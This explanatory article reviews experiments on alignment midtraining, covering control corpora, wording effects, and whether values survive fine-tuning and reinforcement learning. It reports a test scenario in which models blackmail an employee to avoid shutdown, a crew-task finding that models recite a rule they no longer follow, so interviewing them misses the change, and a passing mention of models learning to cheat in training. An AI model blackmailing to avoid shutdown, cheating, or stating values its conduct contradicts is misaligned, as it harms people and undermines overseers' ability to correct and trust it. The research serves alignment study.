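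The textbook questions still closely resemble the others, because the same language model wrote both sets in the same format and on similar themes. In many of the published examples, the aligned option admits a cost with "even though" or "even if", while the misaligned one offers an excuse beginning with "since". A model could learn to prefer options worded like the aligned ones. To check the questions, Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned option less than 1 per cent of the time as a harmless assistant and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. This shows that a strong model can easily identify the right answers, but it doesn't show that a weaker model chooses them for the right reasons.

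Other results suggest that the models learned something fairly narrow. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories worked far less well than documents about the tested scenarios. This may be because much of a novel isn't about the AI, or because the scenario documents resemble the test. The corpora also made little difference to scores on a questionnaire about the five main personality traits. The aligned documents did lower the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between the models on these traits.

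A better test would let the model act without giving it a list of options, for example by giving it tools and a task in which deception would help. Tice and colleagues point out that their models are too weak for this. They chose to use their computing power for several small models instead of one capable model. That is reasonable for a first experiment, but it leaves the link between these answers and how the models behave untested.

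It is also unclear how much such documents would help a stronger model. With the same "You are an AI assistant" prompt, the finished OLMo 3 7B chose the misaligned option on 13.6 per cent of the article questions, almost as rarely as the model trained on documents about aligned AI. It had not been trained on these documents, but had received more than ten times as much pretraining and a stage of reinforcement learning. The ordinary model's 41 per cent may therefore be partly due to how little training it had. The documents also slightly lowered average scores on seven tests of ability, from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47 per cent.

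The study used one model size and one training run per corpus, so the reported errors of 1 or 2 points reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. A gap of 36 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but a small one, such as the 6 points between the ordinary model and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI, could be. The post-training was also light by current standards and included no reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether the effects of training on documents about AI survive more demanding post-training.

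### Why a control needs other text

Continued training on new documents can change a model for reasons other than their content. The model has trained for longer, perhaps on more formal writing, and may have forgotten some of what it knew. To isolate the effect of the content, the researcher has to train another copy of the original model on the same amount of similar text without that content.

In *Teach reality, not ethics*, Northen and Wang (2026) wanted models to avoid irreversible damage to nature even under pressure, such as a threat of shutdown. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on documents about how people, ecosystems and AI depend on one another, rather than on moral arguments. A language model had rewritten these documents from scientific papers. They then tested whether the trained model could find the option that served people, ecosystems and AI in 40 scenarios.

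Their control corpus had the same number of documents, with the same average length and the same proportions of case studies, memos and explanatory articles. The reasoning had the same structure, and the cheap option was the right one equally often. But the documents mentioned no living things, and the downsides they described involved things like capital and reliability.

| Model | Share of scenarios | Number out of 40 |
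| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 0.550 | 22 |
| After the welfare corpus | 0.825 | 33 |
| After the control corpus | 0.425 | 17 |

The model trained on the welfare corpus scored 27.5 points higher than the original model and 40 points higher than the control. The control scored 12.5 points lower than the original, so extra training of this kind may do some harm that the content of the welfare corpus has to offset. However, 12.5 points is only five scenarios, and there was one training run per corpus, so the control training may have had no effect. The 40-point gap between the two trained models is 16 scenarios, which is much harder to explain by the choice of scenarios, although another run could give a different gap.

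The control rules out careful writing as the cause, but it doesn't show that the cause was ecology in particular. The control excluded harm to people as well as to nature, so documents about human welfare alone might have worked just as well. A third corpus could test that.

Northen and Wang found larger changes in larger models. For example, Llama 3.3 70B went from 70 harmful decisions out of 300 to none. But they did not train the larger models on the control corpus, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the content and how much from the extra training. The outcome also depended on the test. Harmful decisions by Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 52 to 6 out of 300 when it divided up a quota itself, but its score barely improved when it had to choose from a list.

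Leaving out the control would have understated the effect of the content in this experiment, but in other cases it can overstate the effect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. The first set was news that the Chinese government had scripted, the second was other state-controlled news on the same topics from the same dates, and the third was a random sample of Chinese web pages.

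All three sets, including the random web pages, made the model's answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable. If the model trained on the scripts had been compared only with the original, an effect that any Chinese text partly produces would have been attributed to the scripts. The scripted news still had the strongest effect. After 6,400 documents, the model's answer was more favourable than the original's almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The second set covered the same events, so the extra effect must come from how the scripts present them.

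This is also some of the best evidence that real political text, rather than text written for an experiment, can give a model a leaning that lasts through post-training. But the post-training was in English, while the main test was in Chinese. The effect was strongest in Chinese and in languages that share characters with it. Post-training in Chinese might have removed more of the leaning.

Datasets with equal numbers of documents can provide different amounts of training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tested whether documents about compassion for animals teach a more general lesson than questions and answers with similar content. The model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens. The model trained on questions and answers learned from about 0.19 million, because it trained only on the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. The documents provided 27 times as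 much relevant text, so any advantage they showed could come from either their form or their quantity.

### Whether the wording matters

A model may learn different values from two documents on the same subject because of how they present it. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote pairs of short passages about animals that were meant to differ in one feature of the writing, such as whether they use moral vocabulary. For each of ten features, they fine-tuned one copy of a base model on 100 passages with the feature and another copy on 100 passages without it. They ran every comparison on both Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, with five random seeds for each. Even a short midtraining stage would use much more text, but using so little makes it practical to run many controlled comparisons.

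They then compared the probabilities the models assigned to two answers to each of 50 questions about animal welfare. Both answers mention the animals' interests in nearly the same words, but only one is in the animals' favor. The preference score is the average log probability per token of that answer minus that of the other answer. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than on passages without it.

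| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | 0.192 | 0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | 0.174 | 0.073 |
| Emotion words | 0.171 | 0.043 (not significant) |
| Praise or criticism | 0.164 | 0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | 0.162 | 0.029 |
| Severe harm | 0.103 | 0.110 |
| Happening now | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
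| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Writing in the first person made no difference to either model. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that text that takes a position passes it on to the model, while text that only describes a scene does not. This fits most of the table, including the negative effect of vivid detail, which might be expected to arouse sympathy. But the effect of certainty nearly vanished in the larger model, while the effect of hedging, almost the opposite of certainty, remained.

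A feature can have a positive number in the table even if training on passages with that feature weakened the model's preference for pro-animal answers. Before any fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions, and Llama's preference score was 0.774. Llama's score fell to 0.656 after training on passages with emotion words and to 0.485 after training on passages without them. Moral vocabulary was one of the few features that raised the score above its starting point, to 0.891.

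Brazilek and Dunn first tried a simpler measure, how well the fine-tuned models predicted questions about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects on this measure. But the passages with moral vocabulary also contained more words about animal welfare, and when the researchers wrote new pairs that shared those words, the effects almost disappeared. The models had learned which words to expect, so the final test uses two answers with the same vocabulary.

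The training passages still differ in more than style. In one pair, the first passage says that people have a moral duty to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts and that neglecting them is cruel. The second says that a protocol requires freeing them because they cause obstruction and contamination. The second passage's reason doesn't involve the animals' suffering, so the model may have responded to the difference in reasons rather than to the moral words.

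## Testing whether values learned early survive later training

Brazilek and Dunn tested their models immediately after training them on the passages about animals. A developer would then train such a model to be an assistant, using far more text than a hundred passages, and that could remove the preference. To find out whether an effect measured in a base model reaches users, a researcher has to apply this later training and measure again.

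The control model needs the same later training because an early effect can disappear in two ways. The figures below are invented and show the share of answers in which a model mentions harm to animals.

| | Before later training | After unrelated data | After data about animal welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on documents about animals | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| Control | 30% | 30% | 90% |

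The early documents made a 40-point difference at first, but none after later training on either dataset. The unrelated data erased what the documents had taught, while the welfare data taught the same thing to the control. Without the control, the early training would seem to have failed in the first case and succeeded in the second.

The answer also depends on the later training the researcher chooses, including its length, whether it supports, opposes or is unrelated to the early value, and whether it uses imitation or reinforcement learning. The amount alone can determine the result, as it did for the reward models whose inherited leanings faded as the preference data grew. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77 per cent on a 26-question test after training on documents about compassion, compared with 40 per cent after training on questions and answers. According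 to the abstract, this advantage was gone after 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The paper's list of contributions says that the improvement survives conventional fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

### Two rules for choosing a crew

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports the most extensive test so far, using models as large as GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters. In its main task, set in an invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. The clerk can follow either of two rules. Under the Coin rule, it chooses the cheapest crew. Under the Charter rule, which does not involve price, it first excludes crews that lack the necessary skill or specialty or have already made three voyages that week. It then chooses the remaining crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for breaking ties.

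The researchers midtrained one copy of the base model on memos, incident reports, audit records and other documents about clerks who follow the Charter. A second copy got documents about clerks who follow the Coin rule, and a third copy, the control, got only ordinary text. Each set of documents contained about 47.5 million tokens. The first two copies trained on their set four times, for a total of about 190 million tokens, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. All three copies then went through a shortened version of OLMo 3's SFT.

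Finally, the researchers fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 example assignments in which both rules select the same crew. These examples teach the model the task without showing which rule to follow. In a second version, they replaced 164 (2 per cent) with cases where the rules disagree and the answer is the cheapest crew. The table shows how often the models then chose the Charter's crew in new cases where the rules disagree.

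| Model | Control, ambiguous examples | Charter documents, ambiguous examples | Control, 2% conflicting | Charter documents, 2% conflicting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5-Air (190 million tokens) | 37% | 90% | 5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B (190 million) | 43% | 75% | 10% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 12B (50 million) | 22% | 65% | 8% | 9% |

The Charter documents raised the rate at which GLM chose the Charter's crew by 53 points with ambiguous examples, but with 164 conflicting examples they raised it by only 8, and the effect disappeared in the Gemma models. Increasing the midtraining from 190 million to 1 billion tokens of Charter documents hardly helped, and GLM still chose the Charter's crew only 17 per cent of the time.

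The paper also says that 164 examples reversed the preference in the other direction, but the figures for GLM don't support this. After training on Coin documents and 164 examples that favour the Charter, the model chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time and the Charter's crew 38 per cent. The control, given the same 164 examples, chose the cheapest crew 9 per cent of the time. The Coin documents still made a 37-point difference, which an appendix does describe as the one case of significant resistance. Most conditions had a single training run, so nobody knows whether the asymmetry would recur.

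### How much conflicting data there was

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* gives three sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The data has 164 examples of 300 to 1,200 tokens each, so the total must be between about 49,000 and 197,000 tokens. The 45,000 figure is therefore slightly too low. The other two are both possible, and they would roughly agree if the 180,000 figure includes both passes through the data.

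The comparison with 190 million tokens is uneven because the model learned only from the assistant's answers, which make up about 2 per cent of each example. Each pass therefore included between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens of conflicting answers. The number of examples is the safer figure to quote.

The conflicting examples also mattered more than their 2 per cent share suggests, because the other 98 per cent fit both rules equally well and so gave no information about which to follow. They had a large effect even on the control, which had no midtraining. With 164 of them, the control's rate of Charter choices fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent when the examples favoured the other rule, and rose to 77 per cent when they favoured the Charter.

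The Bayesian formula given earlier for the persona selection model makes this less surprising. Suppose midtraining makes a Charter-following clerk a million times as likely as a Coin-following one, and each conflicting example is ten times as likely to come from the Coin-following clerk. Six such examples would make the odds even.

But if those were the only two possibilities, equal numbers of examples favouring each rule should cancel out and leave the midtrained preference intact. The researchers tried this with 10 per cent of examples on each side, and most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared. A third possibility would explain this: a clerk who sometimes follows one rule and sometimes the other, which fits the mixed examples best.

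### Endorsing a rule and following it

The two Charter-midtrained versions of GLM, one fine-tuned on ambiguous examples and the other on data with 2 per cent conflicting examples, were nearly indistinguishable in conversation. They answered questions about the Charter's clauses about equally well, and both recited the clauses when asked how they would choose a crew. They also chose keeping to a rule over making a profit about equally often, on questions such as who should get an order when a fairness policy favours one supplier but another is cheaper.

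The difference appeared only when the models assigned crews, so an auditor who had only interviewed them would have missed it. The conflicting examples changed what the model did, at least on the task they demonstrated, but not the preference it stated. A study that tests whether a value survived by asking the model about its values could therefore report that the value lasted when the corresponding conduct did not.

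### Rules without demonstrations

Developers can't demonstrate every situation an assistant will meet, and midtraining is appealing partly because it might teach principles that cover the rest. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on examples that follow the Charter but involve only five of its seven clauses. The other two, the weekly limit and one tie-breaking rule, appeared only in the midtraining documents.

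In cases that depended on the two missing clauses, the documents raised GLM's rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent and Gemma 3 27B's from 26 to 37 per cent. On the five demonstrated clauses, the control did as well as the midtrained models, so the documents added no benefit there.

About half of the documents worked through a particular assignment. When the researchers trained Gemma 3 12B only on documents that describe the Charter in general terms, its rate after ambiguous fine-tuning was 37 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the control and 65 per cent for the usual mixture. Much of what the model learned in midtraining therefore came from examples in the documents, which weakens the idea that models learn a principle from description alone.

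A second task used an invented version of Python. Fine-tuning on some of its rules made the models use the others less. GLM had learned four of the rules only from documents. Before it was trained on any coding examples, it used these rules in 75 per cent of the cases that called for them. After 1,024 examples involving four other rules, the figure was 50 per cent. For Gemma 4 31B, it fell from 60 to 24 per cent. The controls almost never used the rules learned from documents, so the models had lost something that midtraining taught them. Syntax rules aren't values, though, and a model may treat them differently.

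### Reinforcement learning in place of imitation

The researchers also replaced the last stage of fine-tuning with GRPO, which rewarded correct assignments in ambiguous cases. This required a model that could already reason well, so they midtrained the base version of Gemma 4 26B and added the resulting parameter changes to Google's finished assistant.

After SFT on ambiguous examples, the Charter version of this model followed the Charter more often than the control did, by 34 points according to the text and by 20 according to the full results. After GRPO without written reasoning, the advantage was 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the models reasoned before answering, the Charter version started with a moderate advantage that shrank slightly during training. It sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its reasoning, then chose the cheapest crew.

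Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model already produces. Before this last stage, the Charter version of Gemma 4 chose the cheapest crew in 32 per cent of cases and the Charter's crew in 26 per cent. For GLM, the figures were 14 and 33 per cent. The reinforcement learning experiment therefore began with Gemma, in which midtraining had worked less well, and a firmer preference for the Charter's crew might have held up better.

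### Studies with more durable effects

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* builds on a more optimistic paper by Li and colleagues (2026), who trained models on documents about a model specification, a text that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. After this step, called midtraining, they fine-tuned the models on example answers that follow the specification. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports that in Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 2.5 32B misbehaved in 68 per cent of tests where it acted as an agent and could do harm. Fine-tuning alone reduced this to 48 per cent, and midtraining followed by fine-tuning to 5 per cent.

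*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeats this experiment and adds answers that violate the specification. With no such answers, the model misbehaved 6 per cent of the time with midtraining and 44 per cent without. When 2 per cent of the answers were violations, the rates were 31 and 65 per cent. The researchers stress the rise from 6 to 31 per cent, and with 20 per cent violations the midtrained model was back at the original rate of misbehaviour. But at 2 per cent, midtraining's advantage only fell from 38 percentage points to 34. In the crew task, the same share of conflicting examples cut the advantage from 53 points to 8.

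Li and colleagues also claim that midtraining can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. In their simplest case, documents connect a liking for cream cheese with either affordability or America, and fine-tuning then teaches the model only the liking itself. If the documents shape what the model learns from the cheese examples, the two stages should have a positive interaction, meaning that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The repeat experiment measured this interaction for both values in six models. It was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. In several models, the documents about America had a larger effect without the cheese examples than with them.

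In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method that Anthropic uses. They trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. One test was a fictional scenario in which the model can blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. After training on a large set of these documents and stories, followed by generic chat fine-tuning, the blackmail rate was 19 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without the documents and stories. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

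The researchers then gave four versions of a small Claude model the same reinforcement learning. Three had already been trained on the constitution documents and one had not. Those three kept their advantage throughout the reinforcement learning, both on tests of harmful behaviour and on questions about the constitution.

However, this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues chose it because it was the kind most likely to reduce misbehaviour. That makes it a good test of whether the model without the documents would catch up, and that model did not. The experiment can't show whether the documents' effect would withstand rewards for the opposite behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training encourages cheating.

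The direction of the later training is probably the main reason these results differ so much from those of the crew task, but it isn't the only one. In the experiment based on Li and colleagues' work, the other 98 per cent of the examples followed the specification and so pushed against the violations, while nothing in the crew task's fine-tuning data supported the Charter. The crew task's conflicting examples also demonstrated the same task the researchers tested the model on, whereas the blackmail scenario is unlike anything in the constitution documents or the generic chat data.

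The answers in the crew task also gave no reasons, and typically consisted of a voyage number and a crew's name. In another of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, which used ordinary fine-tuning, training on examples of an assistant declining to misbehave reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. Adding a short remark about the Charter to the answers in the crew task had little effect, but such a remark contains much less reasoning than an argument.

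The values differ too. The Charter is an arbitrary procedure from an invented world, which keeps associations from pretraining out of the experiment. But a model that learns not to blackmail people can draw on a vast amount of other text about why blackmail is wrong.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test in which the later training neither supported nor opposed the content of the earlier training. The test used a model about the size of o4-mini and about 340 million tokens of synthetic stories and articles from Tice and colleagues. One copy of the model was trained on documents about AI systems that behave well, another was trained on documents about AI systems that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three were then trained to reason about maths, code and other questions, with no safety training.

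On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though closer together than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When acting as agents, the three models showed no consistent difference. Training on reasoning may have removed a broader effect, or the documents may never have influenced behaviour in situations so different from those they describe. Measuring the same behaviour just before the reasoning training would distinguish between these explanations.

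The good results after reading about badly behaved AI resemble what Tice and colleagues found after post-training, and OpenAI suggests a similar explanation.

### Whether the subject of later training matters

Later training data can affect a value even when the data isn't about that value. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B midtrained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. Using the same settings, they fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general requests with helpful answers and another on 5,000 coding problems. The table gives the scores in English on a test of compassion for animals and a broader test of moral reasoning.

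| Model | Compassion for animals (30 questions) | Moral reasoning (67 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After midtraining | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| After general requests | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| After coding problems | 65.2% | 71.9% |

The drop to 35.7 per cent is too large to be due to chance variation across the 30 questions, as its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16 to 33 points. The rise to 65.2 per cent could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of data also appeared in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data were in English.

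Seawell and colleagues conclude that training for helpfulness erodes compassion learned in midtraining. To show this, they would also need to fine-tune a Llama model that had never read the compassion documents. Training on the general requests may lower any model's score, for example by teaching it to give short, direct answers that raise fewer considerations. The moral reasoning scores suggest this, since they changed in the same directions even though that test covers much more than animals. If the ordinary Llama model also lost 25 points, then fine-tuning would not have reduced the effect of the compassion documents.

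Reinforcement learning on code seems to have lowered the midtrained model's score, although SFT on code did not. The midtrained model scored about 44 per cent on the full set of 114 questions in several languages, based on combining its English and non-English results. After GRPO, the model trained on coding problems scored 30.3 per cent on the same set, and the one trained on general requests scored 15.4 per cent. The two GRPO runs also used different reward models, so the subject of the data may not explain the whole gap between them.

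### Whether models drift back towards pretraining

Some researchers expect later training to undo post-training but leave what a model learned in pretraining largely in place. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity. They start from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, and they treat training as compressing several datasets at once. On this view, a model of limited size does best by giving priority to the largest dataset.

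Now add a small amount of new data. In their theorem, the model's fit to both older datasets gets worse, at rates related by

change in fit to alignment data ≈ k × change in fit to pretraining data,

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are a thousand times as large, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiff one, which stands for pretraining, hardly gives.

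The theorem doesn't quite establish a drift back to pretraining. It describes a model trained on all the data together, whereas developers train in sequence, and a model usually fits the data it saw last especially well. In the theorem, the fit to both datasets also gets worse, so it predicts that a model forgets its alignment faster, not that it returns to its earlier behaviour. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

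Their experiments test two predictions. To see whether models resist alignment, they saved three checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes the difference was tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721, for instance). But the two directions use different answers as training data, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may be easier to predict.

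To test whether models rebound towards their pretrained behaviour, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster in the second round of training before levelling off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These results fit the theory that pretraining pulls models back, but training on unsafe answers would make a model less safe even without that pull.

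Training on unrelated data is a better test, because any drift would then have to come from the model. Tice and colleagues saw no such drift in their models. The crew task results don't fit a simple return to pretraining either. GLM's Charter choices fell from 90 to 13 per cent, well below the control's 37 per cent after ambiguous examples, so the model followed the new data instead of reverting to what it would have done without the Charter documents.

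Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound without reference to pretraining. SFT raises the probability of the answers in the data and lowers that of whatever else the model currently says. A model that puts nearly all its probability on a few answers therefore has the most to lose. In the simplest version of their theory, where training on one answer has no effect on similar ones, this part of the change is proportional to

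rebound = −p₊c₊ + p₋c₋,

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of an aligned and a misaligned answer. The concentration c₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the individual aligned answers, given that the answer is aligned, and c₋ is the same for misaligned answers.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90 per cent of the time, and its other answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, so c₋ is 0.1. If its refusals all use the same words, c₊ is 1 and the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If its refusals are spread evenly over ten wordings, c₊ is 0.1 and the rebound is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, so the identically worded refusals are about eleven times as fragile.

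The formula also applies in reverse, so a strongly misaligned model should rebound towards alignment. A pull towards pretraining would cause this rebound only if the pretrained model was better behaved than the misaligned one.

Huang and colleagues also found that models that had lost their alignment through further fine-tuning regained it faster than they had first acquired it. They saw this with safety training, emergent misalignment and the tone of a model's writing. A model that had returned to its pretrained state would need as long as it did the first time. A value can therefore disappear from a model's behaviour and still leave a trace. Researchers can detect this trace by training the model on that value again and checking whether it learns faster than a model that never had it.
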